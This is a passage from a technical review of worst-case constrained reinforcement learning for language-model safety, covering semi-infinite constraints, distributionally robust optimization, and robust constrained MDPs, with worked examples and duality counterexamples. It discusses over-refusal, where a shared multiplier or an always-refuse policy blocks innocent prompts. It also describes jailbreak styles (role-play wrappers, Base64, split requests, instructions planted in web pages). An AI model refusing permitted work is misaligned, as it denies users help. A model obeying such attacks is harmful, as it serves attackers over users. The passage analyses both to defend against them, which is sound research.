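A worst case for helpfulness would also be hard to define. Annotators only compare responses to the same prompt, so the zero of the reward can differ from one prompt to the next. This shifts the average over $D$ by a constant, which doesn't affect training, but it could make almost any prompt the one with the lowest reward. Costs don't have this problem if labels fix their zero. Even with a perfect reward model, many of the least helpful responses would be refusals of harmful requests, which the policy is supposed to give.

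*Adversarial Robustness with Semi-Infinite Constrained Learning* (Robey, Chamon and colleagues, 2021) studies this problem for image classifiers with the objective and constraint swapped. It minimizes the loss under the worst change to each image, while keeping the average loss on unchanged images below a limit $\rho$. The equivalent for a language model would minimize worst-case harm while keeping average helpfulness above a floor. Both versions involve a tradeoff between worst-case and average performance. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (Robey, 2024) reports experiments on two networks in which raising $\rho$ lowered accuracy on unchanged images and raised it under attack. A developer who must keep harm below a fixed level needs the version with harm in the constraint.

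Four formulations make the worst case precise. They differ mainly in what the adversary may choose.

| Formulation | Treatment of cost | What the adversary may choose |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Semi-infinite constraint | $C(x)\le d$ for every $x\in X$ | any prompt in $X$ |
| Min-max penalty | subtract $\Lambda\max_{x\in X}\max(C(x)-d,0)$ from $J(\pi)$ | any prompt in $X$, with a finite penalty for exceeding the limit |
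| DRO | $\mathbb{E}_{x\sim Q}[C(x)]\le d$ for every $Q$ within distance $\epsilon$ of $D$ | a distribution of prompts near $D$ |
| RCMDP | expected cumulative cost at most $d$ in every environment in a set $U$ | how the environment responds at each step |

### A separate limit for every prompt

A semi-infinite problem has finitely many variables, here the network's weights, and infinitely many constraints. If prompt length is capped, the set of possible prompts is finite, but nobody can list $10^{450}$ prompts, so methods for infinite sets are still the relevant ones.

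*Semi-Infinitely Constrained Markov Decision Processes and Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2023) extends the CMDP in this way. The model has a cost function $c_y$ and a budget $u_y$ for every $y$ in a set $Y$, and it is an ordinary CMDP when $Y$ is finite. In one example, a ship has to keep its pollution below a threshold at every place in a region. The paper's first algorithm solves the problem for a short list of constraints, finds the $y$ whose constraint the solution violates most, adds that constraint to the list and repeats until the largest violation is below a tolerance. Safe RLHF followed roughly the same pattern, with attacks written by hand between training rounds.

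The guarantee for the ship does not apply to prompts. It requires costs that vary smoothly with $y$, but changing one token can turn a harmless prompt into a harmful one. The bound on the number of rounds also grows exponentially with the dimension of $Y$, and a 100-token prompt needs at least one dimension per token. If the bound is 100 rounds for the two dimensions of a sea chart, it is at least $10^{100}$ for 100 dimensions.

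The ship always starts from the same distribution of states and only the cost function varies, whereas for jailbreaks the cost function is fixed and the starting state varies. *Feasible Actor-Critic* (Ma, Guan and colleagues, 2021) covers this second case by setting a separate limit for each starting state. One of its examples is emergency braking. A car that can slow down by at most 5 m/s² needs 40 metres to stop from 20 m/s, so if it starts 30 metres from an obstacle, no policy can prevent a crash. Ma and colleagues therefore impose the limit only on starting states from which at least one policy can meet it. Meeting the limit is easier for a language model than for the car, because the model can refuse.

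### A penalty on the worst prompt

All the limits hold exactly when the largest $C(x)$ in $X$ is at most $d$. A developer can therefore replace the whole collection of constraints with one penalty:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{x\in X}\;\Big[J(\pi)-\Lambda\max\big(C(x)-d,\,0\big)\Big].$$

The argument for the fixed penalty in *Certifiable Safe RLHF* also applies here, but it now bounds the violation on the worst prompt instead of the mean violation. If no policy's $J$ is more than 10 above that of the best policy within the limits, and $\Lambda=1{,}000$, an exact solution exceeds the limit by at most 0.01 on any prompt in $X$. But the training loop must find the worst prompt in $X$ at each step, and if it misses that prompt, the computed penalty is too small.

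Adversarial training usually has a slightly different form, and the difference matters. Mądry and colleagues take the worst change to each image but then average over images. For prompts, the matching constraint is

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\Big[\max_{x'\in N(x)}C(x')\Big]\le d,$$

where $N(x)$ contains the rewordings and wrappers an attacker could apply to the request $x$. Suppose costs lie between 0 and 1, $d=1\%$, and 1% of the requests in $D$ are harmful. If no rewording makes the other requests harmful, the policy can give in to a jailbreak on every harmful request and still meet the limit. This is the $d/p$ bound from before, with requests in place of prompts. Training on harmful requests alone reduces the problem, but rare kinds of harmful request still count for little.

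Robey and colleagues convert the averaged form into a semi-infinite one. They give each example its own bound $t(x)$, require the loss to be at most $t(x)$ for every allowed change to the example, and minimize the average of $t$. For costs, the constraints are $C(x')\le t(x)$ for every $x'\in N(x)$. Fixing $t(x)=d$ for all $x$ gives the strict worst-case constraint, while the averaged form lets $t(x)$ rise on some requests if it falls on others.

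The multipliers also have a useful interpretation. Give each prompt in a finite $X$ a multiplier $\lambda(x)$, let $\Lambda$ be their sum, and let $q(x)=\lambda(x)/\Lambda$. Then

$$\sum_{x\in X}\lambda(x)\big(C(x)-d\big)=\Lambda\Big(\mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}[C(x)]-d\Big).$$

Choosing a multiplier for every prompt is therefore the same as choosing a distribution $q$ of attack prompts and one overall weight $\Lambda$ on harm. Robey and colleagues prove a similar result for perturbed images, replacing the search for a single worst perturbation with a search over distributions of them. At the optimum, $q$ assigns probability only to prompts whose harm is exactly at the limit.

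### Distributions near the training data

In distributionally robust optimization, the adversary chooses a distribution $Q$ close to $D$. *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* (2025) uses this idea to prepare a model for users who differ from those in its training data. Attackers also shift the distribution of prompts. HC-RLHF's guarantee assumes that prompts in deployment follow the training distribution, and Chittepu and colleagues name adversarial adaptation as one reason this assumption might fail.

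The most common measure of closeness is the KL divergence,

$$\text{KL}(Q\,\|\,D)=\sum_x Q(x)\log\frac{Q(x)}{D(x)},$$

in units called nats when the logarithm is natural. The constraint then requires $\mathbb{E}_{x\sim Q}[C(x)]\le d$ for every $Q$ with $\text{KL}(Q\,\|\,D)\le\epsilon$. Checking every such $Q$ sounds impossible, but a short derivation reduces the problem to a search over one number.

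Pick any $\tau>0$ and tilt $D$ towards costly prompts:

$$Q_\tau(x)=\frac{D(x)\,e^{C(x)/\tau}}{Z_\tau},\qquad Z_\tau=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\big[e^{C(x)/\tau}\big].$$

Writing out $\text{KL}(Q\,\|\,Q_\tau)$ and rearranging gives, for any $Q$ with a finite divergence from $D$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim Q}[C(x)]=\tau\log Z_\tau+\tau\,\text{KL}(Q\,\|\,D)-\tau\,\text{KL}(Q\,\|\,Q_\tau).$$

The last divergence is never negative, and the middle one is at most $\epsilon$ inside the ball. So $\tau\epsilon+\tau\log Z_\tau$ is an upper bound on the mean cost under every permitted $Q$, whatever the value of $\tau$. The lowest of these bounds is exact, because the mean is linear in $Q$ and the ball is convex with $D$ strictly inside it:

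$$\sup_{\text{KL}(Q\|D)\le\epsilon}\mathbb{E}_{x\sim Q}[C(x)]=\inf_{\tau>0}\Big\{\tau\epsilon+\tau\log\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\big[e^{C(x)/\tau}\big]\Big\}.$$

The right-hand side is the log-sum-exp dual, which can be estimated using only samples from $D$. The second term is close to the ordinary mean when $\tau$ is large and approaches the highest cost on any prompt with positive probability as $\tau$ shrinks. Apart from sampling error, a poor choice of $\tau$ makes the constraint stricter than necessary but never too loose.

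Hu and Hong, in *Kullback-Leibler Divergence Constrained Distributionally Robust Optimization*, showed that this kind of min-max problem becomes a single convex minimization. Their paper also covers expectation constraints with an uncertain distribution, which is the case here. A neural network's loss is not convex in its weights, so training keeps the formula but is no longer guaranteed to find the optimum. The survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) gives duality results for φ-divergences, the wider family that includes KL. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, by Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026), presents WARDEN, a method that applies the log-sum-exp form to adversarial prompts and can add helpfulness as a plain average.

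A small ball is enough to reject the policy with costs of $-1$ on 90% of prompts and $+5$ on the other 10%. Its mean cost reaches zero when the probability of the harmful prompts rises from one tenth to one sixth. This shift takes a divergence of only 0.021 nats, so the policy violates a limit of zero for any larger $\epsilon$. The dual gives the same result, with a best $\tau$ of about 10.2 and a bound of zero at $\epsilon=0.021$. But negative costs can still offset harm. If the harmless responses cost $-10$ instead of $-1$, the policy satisfies the limit until $\epsilon$ reaches 0.93.

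### Rare prompts and missing prompts

Putting all the weight on a set of prompts with probability $p$ under $D$ requires a divergence of at least $\log(1/p)$, which is 13.8 nats when $p$ is one in a million.

The adversary needs a much smaller $\epsilon$ to move only part of the weight onto a rare set. With $\epsilon=1$, it can raise the probability of a one-in-a-million set to about 9.5%. If $d=1\%$ and all other costs are zero, the mean cost on that set can be at most about 10.5%, whereas a constraint on the plain average would allow 100%. Even a set with a probability of $10^{-30}$ can reach 1.6%. In theory, a KL ball is therefore a large improvement over the average, as long as $D$ gives the jailbreak any probability above zero.

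In training, the ball surrounds a finite sample of prompts. A prompt missing from the sample has an empirical probability of zero, so any $Q$ that gives it any probability has infinite divergence. *Distributionally Robust Learning* (2021) notes that KL balls in general allow no probability outside the outcomes in the data. With 30,000 different training prompts, putting all the weight on one of them takes $\log 30{,}000\approx10.3$ nats. Once $\epsilon$ reaches that value, the constraint applies to the worst training prompt, and increasing $\epsilon$ further has no effect. No radius protects against a family of jailbreaks that is absent from the sample, as a rare one probably will be.

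Some other divergences allow new prompts. *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance* (2016) attributes the exclusion of new prompts to divergences that become infinite when $Q$ gives probability to an outcome that has none under $D$, as KL does. Total variation, half the sum of $|Q(x)-D(x)|$, stays finite. Within a total variation of $\rho$, the adversary can move a share $\rho$ of the probability to any prompt. If the policy's cost is zero on all of $D$, the constraint becomes $\rho\max_x C(x)\le d$. With $\rho=10\%$ and $d=1\%$, the cost must be at most 10% on every possible prompt. This constraint covers the worst case, but it treats all new prompts alike, so the developer must again search the full set of strings.

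### Distance between prompts

Given a metric $\rho(x,x')$ on prompts, the Wasserstein distance between $D$ and $Q$ is the smallest average $\rho$ needed to turn $D$ into $Q$ by moving probability from prompt to prompt. Blanchet, Kuhn and colleagues (2023), in *Unifying Distributionally Robust Optimization via Optimal Transport Theory*, explain that divergences measure changes in how likely outcomes are, while Wasserstein distances measure changes to the outcomes themselves. A Wasserstein ball can therefore include distributions that put probability on prompts that never appear in the data.

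Its dual is

$$\sup_{W(Q,D)\le\epsilon}\mathbb{E}_{x\sim Q}[C(x)]=\inf_{\gamma\ge0}\Big\{\gamma\epsilon+\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\Big[\max_{x'}\big(C(x')-\gamma\,\rho(x,x')\big)\Big]\Big\}.$$

The inner maximum is again a search for an attack, with a penalty of $\gamma$ per unit of distance. At $\epsilon=0$ the constraint is the ordinary average. *Distributionally Robust Optimization for Sequential Decision Making* (2018) describes the opposite extreme, where $\epsilon$ is at least the largest distance between any two points. The ball then contains every single-point distribution, which gives the full worst case.

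Nobody has a metric on text that puts jailbreaks near the requests they disguise and harmless prompts far from harmful ones. "How do I kill a Python process?" is a few words away from a question about murder. A role-play jailbreak may add 200 tokens around an unchanged request. The same request in Base64, a way of encoding data as letters and digits, shares almost no tokens with the original. A second neural network could measure distance in meaning, but the attacker only needs a prompt whose meaning the two networks represent differently.

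The budget $\epsilon$ also limits only the average change per prompt. Suppose the metric counts changed or added tokens, costs lie between 0 and 1, the limit on mean cost is $d=1\%$, and $\epsilon=1$. Moving 1% of the probability to a jailbreak that adds 100 tokens uses the whole budget and raises the mean cost by at most 1 percentage point. A policy with no other harm therefore meets the limit even if the jailbreak always works. Holding the cost on that jailbreak to 10% would require $\epsilon=10$, an average change of ten tokens per prompt.

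*Data-driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric* (2015) gives a different reason to use Wasserstein balls. A Wasserstein ball of the right size contains the true distribution with a stated confidence, while KL balls typically do not. This guarantee is useful when the error comes from random sampling, but an attacker does not draw prompts from any fixed distribution, so training data cannot determine how large $\epsilon$ should be.

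### Jailbreaks as a robust decision process

A robust constrained MDP moves the uncertainty into the environment:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{P\in U}V_r(\pi,P)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\max_{P\in U}V_c(\pi,P)\le d.$$

Here $P$ gives the probability of each next state given the current state and action, $U$ is the uncertainty set, and $V_r$ and $V_c$ are the expected cumulative reward and cost. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) introduces the unconstrained version, in which the decision maker plans against uncertain transition probabilities while the distribution of starting states is fixed.

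A single-turn jailbreak does not fit this scheme directly. The attacker chooses the starting state but has no influence on the transitions, because appending a token is deterministic. Adding an artificial first state fixes this mismatch. The policy can take only one action there, and the adversary decides which prompt in $X$ comes next. All later transitions are deterministic.

The standard form also evaluates reward in the worst environment, so it again measures worst-case helpfulness, which makes little sense for prompts. The natural goal needs one set of environments for reward, where the first step always draws the prompt from $D$, and another for cost, where the first step may lead to any prompt in $X$.

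In a conversation, the attacker controls more than the first message. When the model ends its turn, the next state is the transcript plus whatever the user types, so an attacker can read the reply before choosing the next message and can break a failed request into smaller pieces. If the model uses tools, the attacker may not be the user. For example, a user might ask an assistant to summarize a web page that contains instructions planted by a stranger. The starting state is then an ordinary prompt from $D$, and a constraint on first messages alone would miss the attack because the harm enters through a transition, in the text that the tool returns.

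One way to keep the simpler form is to put whole transcripts in $X$ and limit the cost of the next reply after each. This covers every conversation turn by turn, but it also includes transcripts with fake replies that the model would never have written, so it is stricter than necessary for a chat window. Ten replies that are each just below the limit can still add up to something harmful. Limiting the total cost of the conversation addresses this but requires the full RCMDP, which is hard to solve in general.

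*Learning Natural Language Constraints for Safe Reinforcement Learning of Language Agents* (Chua, Wang and Yao, 2025) defines a CMDP for text in which the transitions can change. States are token sequences, actions are next tokens, and the transition function is $T(s'\mid s,a,\theta)$, where $\theta$ stands for the kind of text the model encounters. Different values of $\theta$ might represent standard English, text with spelling mistakes, or text perturbed to trigger toxic output. The model learns several cost functions, each with its own threshold, from examples of good and bad behaviour.

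One value of $\theta$ represents an attack, but no adversary chooses $\theta$. Training draws it from a distribution $P(\theta)$ and minimizes the CVaR of the constraint violations. This controls a tail of $P(\theta)$, so an attack that is rare enough under $P(\theta)$ still has little influence, even though Chua and colleagues describe the method as ensuring safety in worst-case scenarios. Replacing the draw with a maximum over $\theta$ would make their model robust on the cost side.

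### One multiplier per prompt

If the policy can be any distribution over responses, the single-turn problem is surprisingly easy. The objective $J(\pi)$ is a sum of terms, one for each prompt, and each constraint involves the responses to only one prompt. The problem therefore splits into separate problems:

$$\max_{\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}[r(x,y)]-\beta\,\text{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad C(x)\le d.$$

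The solution again weights each response by $e^{(r-\lambda c)/\beta}$, as under the average constraint, except that $\lambda$ now depends on the prompt.

If the unconstrained policy already meets the limit on $x$, then $\lambda(x)=0$ and the policy stays the same. Otherwise, $\lambda(x)$ rises until $C(x)=d$. Since a higher multiplier never raises the expected cost, bisection finds $\lambda(x)$.

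Suppose a harmful prompt has two possible responses, an answer with cost 1 and a refusal with cost 0, equally likely under the reference policy. Let $\beta=0.5$ and $d=1\%$. If the answer's reward is 1 higher than the refusal's, the prompt needs $\lambda(x)\approx3.30$. If a cleverly written prompt raises the difference to 4, it needs $\lambda(x)\approx6.30$. A policy that used 3.30 for both would answer the clever prompt 80% of the time.

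Sharing a multiplier can also cause unnecessary refusals. Suppose that, on Safe RLHF's scale, answering an innocent question has reward 1 and cost $-1$, while refusing has reward 0 and cost $-5$. Both meet a cost limit of zero, so $\lambda(x)=0$ and the policy answers 88% of the time. With a shared multiplier of 1, it answers 0.25% of the time. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes the same pattern in control problems, where a single multiplier usually makes the policy too cautious in safe states and leaves it unsafe in dangerous ones.

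The average constraint needs only one multiplier, which *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* finds by solving a one-dimensional convex problem. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) gives every pair of responses in a preference dataset its own constraint and multiplier. These constraints are finite in number and don't cover prompts outside the dataset.

A real language model uses the same weights for every prompt, so the problems are no longer separate, and training it to refuse one request changes its responses to similar ones. The multipliers also affect one another in Ma and colleagues' method, which replaces the table of values $\lambda(s)$ with a neural network that takes a state and outputs its multiplier. Zhang, Yang and colleagues found that such networks can penalize safe states close to dangerous ones. When the policy changes and visits other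 states, the networks can also lose penalties that are still needed. The innocent XSTest prompts with alarming words are probably the closest equivalent of those safe states.

The harm rate on each prompt is also unknown. To be 95% confident that it is below 1% for one prompt, an evaluator needs 299 sampled responses with no harmful ones. For 30,000 prompts, that is about 9 million responses. The cost model also has to classify each of them correctly, including responses to jailbreaks unlike anything in its training data.

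For prompts that training never includes, no step sets $\lambda(x)$ at all.

### The policy that always refuses

A policy that gives the same short refusal to every prompt satisfies the worst-case constraint if the refusal's cost is below $d$ on every prompt in $X$, however large $X$ is and however clever the attacker. If costs range from 0 to 1, the refusal has zero cost and $d=1\%$, the policy can even respond in any way at all with a probability of up to 1% and still satisfy the constraint.

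This policy shows that the constraint is achievable. It also provides the slack that strong duality usually needs, though RePO's limit on every individual response may rule that slack out. The assumption about the cost of refusing needs checking, because a cost model can score some refusals too high and a refusal can itself do harm, for instance when someone asks what to do about an overdose. If the cost function counts that harm and the refusal's cost exceeds $d$, the policy has to give a safe answer instead.

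Methods should therefore be judged by how much of $J(\pi)$ they preserve, not only by whether they meet the limit. The split into separate problems provides a benchmark. With an unrestricted policy class, the constraint lowers reward only on prompts in $D$ where the unconstrained policy exceeds the limit. Innocent prompts that the unconstrained policy already handles within the limit keep $\lambda(x)=0$. If a trained model becomes less helpful on those prompts, the cause is the shared weights, the cost model or the training method, and a better method could in principle recover the loss.

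Ma and colleagues claim that, under convexity assumptions, a separate limit for each state gives at least as much reward as a limit on the average. But by their earlier theorem, every policy that meets all the separate limits also meets the average one when every starting state can be made safe, so the best reward under separate limits can at most equal the best reward under the average limit. Their experiments did find higher rewards with separate limits than with earlier methods, but that must come from how well the algorithms trained.

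The objective also ignores prompts outside $D$, so refusing every prompt in $X$ that $D$ doesn't produce does not lower $J(\pi)$. Some of those prompts will be innocent questions in an unusual style or a rare language, and a helpfulness score measured on $D$ will not show that the model refuses them. Grand-Clément makes a related point about ordinary MDPs, where a policy that is optimal for one starting distribution need not act well in states it never visits from that distribution.

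Chua and colleagues' experiment gives a small example of safety without much usefulness. Their agent crosses a five-by-five grid, described to it in text, and has to avoid a danger cell. During training, a second danger cell appears. The version built on DistilBERT, a small language model, never entered a danger cell before or after the change, but it reached the goal safely only 20% of the time. An agent that never left its starting cell would also have had no violations. A version with a hand-written constraint reached the goal safely 90% of the time, but averaged 0.08 violations before the change and 0.036 after it.

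## Solving robust constrained decision processes

When an attacker can read each reply before choosing the next message, limiting the total harm of a conversation means solving an RCMDP. Most RCMDP algorithms come from control and robotics, where the uncertainty comes from things like slippery floors and worn motors. The first algorithms adapted the primal-dual loop, but strong duality can fail when the environment is uncertain. Later algorithms avoid duality, but gradient descent can get stuck at a bad policy. Some RCMDPs are so hard that probably no efficient algorithm solves them.

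### The problem and rectangularity

The theory of RCMDPs mostly assumes finitely many states and actions, a distribution $\mu$ of starting states and a discount factor $\gamma<1$. As before, the adversary picks an environment $P$, with next-state probabilities $P(s'\mid s,a)$, from a set $U$. Papers in this field often write the objective as a cost too, so $c_0$ is the cost to minimize and $c_1,\dots,c_N$ are the costs with limits $d_1,\dots,d_N$. Each cost lies between 0 and 1 per step. The expected total of cost $n$ is

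$$V_n(\pi,P)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{h=0}^{\infty}\gamma^h c_n(s_h,a_h)\Big],$$

which cannot exceed $1/(1-\gamma)$, or 10 when $\gamma=0.9$. The problem is

$$\min_{\pi}\;\max_{P\in U}V_0(\pi,P)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\max_{P\in U}V_n(\pi,P)\le d_n\;\text{ for }n=1,\dots,N.$$

The adversary chooses an environment separately for each maximum. The policy is stationary, meaning that its action probabilities depend only on the current state.

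Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem showed in 2013 that with no restriction on $U$, even computing the worst-case cost of one fixed policy is NP-hard. (A fast algorithm for an NP-hard problem would also solve thousands of other problems for which nobody has found one.) The usual remedy is to assume $(s,a)$-rectangularity:

$$U=\prod_{s,a}U_{s,a}.$$

The adversary then chooses the next-state distribution independently for each state and action. On an icy floor, a rectangular adversary can make one spot slippery for left turns and dry for right turns, although real weather would affect both. Policies that prepare for such combinations can be too cautious. In return, dynamic programming can evaluate a policy by applying this equation repeatedly until the values settle:

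$$V(s)=\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\Big[c(s,a)+\gamma\max_{p\in U_{s,a}}\sum_{s'}p(s')V(s')\Big].$$

Two looser forms of rectangularity keep this advantage. Under $s$-rectangularity, the adversary chooses independently at each state but jointly across that state's actions. Under $r$-rectangularity, each next-state distribution is a mixture of $r$ distributions with known weights, and the adversary chooses each of the $r$ distributions independently.

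### Why the duality proof fails

In an ordinary CMDP there is only one environment $P$. Let $\rho_P^\pi(s,a)$ be the expected discounted number of times that policy $\pi$ takes action $a$ in state $s$. Every total cost is a weighted sum of these visits, so with one constraint the Lagrangian is

$$\sum_{s,a}\rho_P^\pi(s,a)\,\big[c_0(s,a)+\lambda c_1(s,a)\big]-\lambda d_1.$$

This is linear in the visit counts, and the visit counts that policies can produce form a convex set, so swapping the minimum over policies and the maximum over multipliers does not change the value. This property is called strong duality.

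With several environments, let $P_0$ be the worst one for the objective and $P_1$ the worst one for the constraint. The Lagrangian becomes

$$\sum_{s,a}\rho_{P_0}^\pi(s,a)\,c_0(s,a)+\lambda\sum_{s,a}\rho_{P_1}^\pi(s,a)\,c_1(s,a)-\lambda d_1.$$

The two sums now count visits in different environments, so they no longer combine into one linear function. *Near-Optimal Policy Identification in Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Epigraph Form* (Kitamura, Kozuno and colleagues, 2024) identifies this as the point where the standard proof fails. The worst environments also change with the policy, so the visit counts under them need not form a convex set. *Primal-Only Actor Critic Algorithm for Robust Constrained Average Cost MDPs* (Satheesh, Sathish and colleagues, 2025) explains that without convexity, a policy with slack no longer guarantees strong duality.

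*Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2025) disproves the theorem itself with a two-state counterexample. (This team is different from the one behind *Feasible Actor-Critic*.) The two states are like a robot's workplace and its charger. The robot earns 1 for each step at work and must spend a minimum amount of time at the charger. At work it can stay or try to leave, which succeeds with a probability between 25% and 75%. From the charger it always goes back to work.

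Let $\gamma=0.5$, so that the discounted steps add up to 2, and require at least 1/9 of a step at the charger. (The original numbers require a full step, which no policy can guarantee, since the most charging time that any policy can be sure of is 2/9.) Let $x$ be the probability that the robot tries to leave. Reward is lowest when leaving succeeds 75% of the time, and charging time is lowest when it succeeds 25% of the time:

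$$V_{\text{work}}=\frac{1}{0.5+0.1875x},\qquad V_{\text{charge}}=\frac{0.125x}{0.5+0.0625x}.$$

The best policy that meets the requirement has $x=8/17$ and a reward of 1.700. The best multiplier is about 2.45, and the dual value there is 1.727, so strong duality fails, with a gap of 0.027. At that multiplier, the Lagrangian is highest for a robot that never tries to leave and for one that always tries. The first never charges, and the second charges twice as long as necessary. A loop that finds the best policy for each multiplier would jump between these two and never reach $x=8/17$.

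If the success rate were known, work and charging would always add up to 2 discounted steps. Reward would fall linearly as charging time rose, and there would be no gap.

A coin toss at the start of each run closes the gap here. If the robot follows "never leave" on heads and "always try to leave" on tails, its worst-case reward is 1.727 and its worst-case charging time is exactly 1/9. But the robot has to remember the toss, so its policy is no longer stationary. *Distributionally Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Strong Duality* (Zhang, Panaganti and colleagues, 2024) proves strong duality for randomized mixtures of policies like this one.

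### Algorithms that use the Lagrangian anyway

The first RCMDP algorithms kept the Lagrange multiplier. *Robust Constrained-MDPs* (Russel and colleagues, 2020) used a standard policy gradient but replaced the ordinary value function with a worst-case estimate. Wang, Miao and Zou (2022) objected, as Ma and colleagues recount, that this update does not follow the gradient of the worst-case value because it ignores how the worst environment depends on the policy. Wang, Miao and Zou's primal-dual method corrects the gradient but assumes strong duality. Mankowitz and colleagues (2020) used a Lagrangian for continuous control with an inaccurate model. According to Satheesh and colleagues, none of these papers bounds the number of steps its algorithm needs.

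Bossens (2023) proposed a robust Lagrangian, which evaluates the objective and constraint in the single environment that is worst for the two combined. Using one environment makes the Lagrangian linear in the visits again, but it also changes the problem. In the robot example, evaluating work and charging in the same environment gives a value of $2-1/9\approx1.889$, although no stationary policy that meets the requirement can guarantee more than 1.700.

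Even with the right multiplier, descent on the Lagrangian can stop at a local minimum that is not global. Kitamura and colleagues constructed an RCMDP with two environments in which a small change of policy lowers the objective in one and raises the constraint cost in the other. The two gradients cancel, and a slight adjustment makes the policy a strict local minimum. They proved that such cases exist for every discount factor $\gamma$, with the Lagrangian at the local minimum at least $3\gamma/(16(1-\gamma))$ above its global minimum, or about 1.69 at $\gamma=0.9$.

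### The epigraph method and its erratum

Their remedy was to avoid adding the gradients at all. The epigraph form of the problem introduces a target $b$ for the objective and asks for the lowest target that some policy can meet along with all the limits:

$$\min_{b}\;b\quad\text{subject to}\quad\min_\pi\;\max\Big\{\max_{P\in U}V_0(\pi,P)-b,\;\;\max_{n\ge1}\max_{P\in U}V_n(\pi,P)-d_n\Big\}\le0.$$

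EpiRC-PGS has two loops. The outer loop finds the target $b$ by bisection. For each $b$, the inner loop minimizes the largest violation, counting any excess of the objective over $b$ as a violation. Each iteration finds the largest violation and takes a gradient step to reduce it, using the gradient of only one cost in one environment. If the minimum is above zero, no policy can meet both the target and the limits, so the outer loop raises $b$; otherwise it lowers $b$. With $\gamma=0.9$, eleven rounds of bisection narrow the range for $b$ from 10 to below 0.005.

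Kitamura and colleagues claimed that EpiRC-PGS was the first algorithm guaranteed to find a near-optimal policy in any RCMDP whose worst-case costs and gradients can be computed. It would need on the order of $\epsilon^{-4}$ policy evaluations, ignoring logarithmic factors, to come within $\epsilon$ of the best objective and exceed no limit by more than $\epsilon$. In their tests on small random environments with five constraints, EpiRC-PGS found feasible policies with low costs in all three settings, while Lagrangian methods failed to find feasible policies in some.

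A later erratum withdraws the guarantee. The proof required every point where the inner loop can stop to be a global minimum, and the argument for this contains an error about ties. Suppose two environments are equally bad, and the cost has slope $+1$ in one and $-1$ in the other. If the policy can move by up to 1 in either direction, each slope on its own gives a predicted improvement of 1, but their average is zero and gives a predicted improvement of 0. The proof treated these two quantities as equal. At a tie, descent can stop wherever some average of the slopes is zero, so the conflict between gradients returns.

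The reformulation and the bisection are still sound, because that part of the analysis assumes an accurate solver for the inner loop, but such a solver is missing.

Wang, Ho and Petrik (2023) had also made a mistake in proving a similar guarantee for robust MDPs without constraints. Their proof bounded a non-negative quantity by a non-positive one. Kitamura and colleagues noticed that error in 2024 and offered their own theorem as the correction.

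### A trap with three states

Both proofs were trying to establish subgradient dominance. This property means that a policy's distance from the optimum is at most a constant times the improvement that its local slope promises. If it holds, a policy with no local improvement left must be optimal. Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs*, disproved it in general with two environments, three states and two actions:

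| State | Action | Next state in $P_1$ | Next state in $P_2$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $s_1$ | $a_1$ | $s_1$ | $s_2$ |
| $s_1$ | $a_2$ | $s_+$ | $s_1$ |
| $s_2$ | $a_1$ | $s_1$ | $s_2$ |
| $s_2$ | $a_2$ | $s_2$ | $s_+$ |
| $s_+$ | either | $s_2$ | $s_1$ |

Leaving $s_+$ has a cost of 1, and everything else has a cost of 0. The agent starts in $s_1$ or $s_2$ with probability 0.45 each and in $s_+$ with probability 0.1. The discount factor is $\gamma=0.9$. $P_2$ is the same as $P_1$ with $s_1$ and $s_2$ swapped.

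An agent that always takes $a_1$ never enters $s_+$, so it incurs a cost only if it starts there. Its cost is therefore 0.1 in both environments, and no policy can do better. An agent that always takes $a_2$ also incurs a cost one step after starting in $s_1$ (under $P_1$) or $s_2$ (under $P_2$), so its cost is $0.1+0.45\times0.9=0.505$.

Gradient descent that starts from "always $a_2$" stays close to it. Suppose the agent takes $a_1$ with a small probability $x$ in $s_1$ and $y$ in $s_2$. To first order, its costs are

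$$V(P_1)\approx0.505-0.041x+7.33y,\qquad V(P_2)\approx0.505+7.33x-0.041y.$$

Under $P_1$, taking $a_1$ in $s_1$ delays the cost by a step, which lowers it slightly. Taking $a_1$ in $s_2$ is much worse, because the agent leaves a state where it could have stayed without incurring cost and moves to one that leads to $s_+$. Under $P_2$, the effects in $s_1$ and $s_2$ are swapped. Raising $x$ to 1% therefore lowers the cost under $P_1$ to about 0.5046 and raises it under $P_2$ to about 0.578. The worst-case cost increases, as it does for any other small change.

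With a step size of 0.01, a step along the gradient for $P_1$ raises $x$ to about 0.0002 and leaves $y$ at zero. This makes $P_2$ the worst environment. A step along its gradient returns $x$ to zero and raises $y$ to about 0.0002, which makes $P_1$ the worst again. Kitamura and colleagues prove that for any small enough step size $\eta$, the probabilities never move more than $3\eta$ from their values in the starting policy.

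Larger steps would have to cross a region of higher cost. A policy that takes each action half the time has a cost of about 1.94, almost four times that of the policy where descent is stuck. Only a nearly complete switch to $a_1$ lowers the cost.

The set $\{P_1,P_2\}$ is not rectangular because the adversary must use the same environment everywhere. If it could choose between them separately at each state and action, an agent that always takes $a_2$ would return to $s_+$ every second step and incur a cost of about 4.79. "Always $a_2$" would then no longer be a local minimum, so in this example a stronger adversary would make the problem easier to solve.

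### Some RCMDPs are hard for every algorithm

A better algorithm might avoid this particular trap, but Kitamura and colleagues also prove two results that apply to all algorithms. The first concerns problems with a finite set of environments and a single known cost. For any fixed $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, finding a policy within $\epsilon$ of the best worst-case cost is NP-hard for every

$$\epsilon<\frac{\gamma^3}{2(1-\gamma)}.$$

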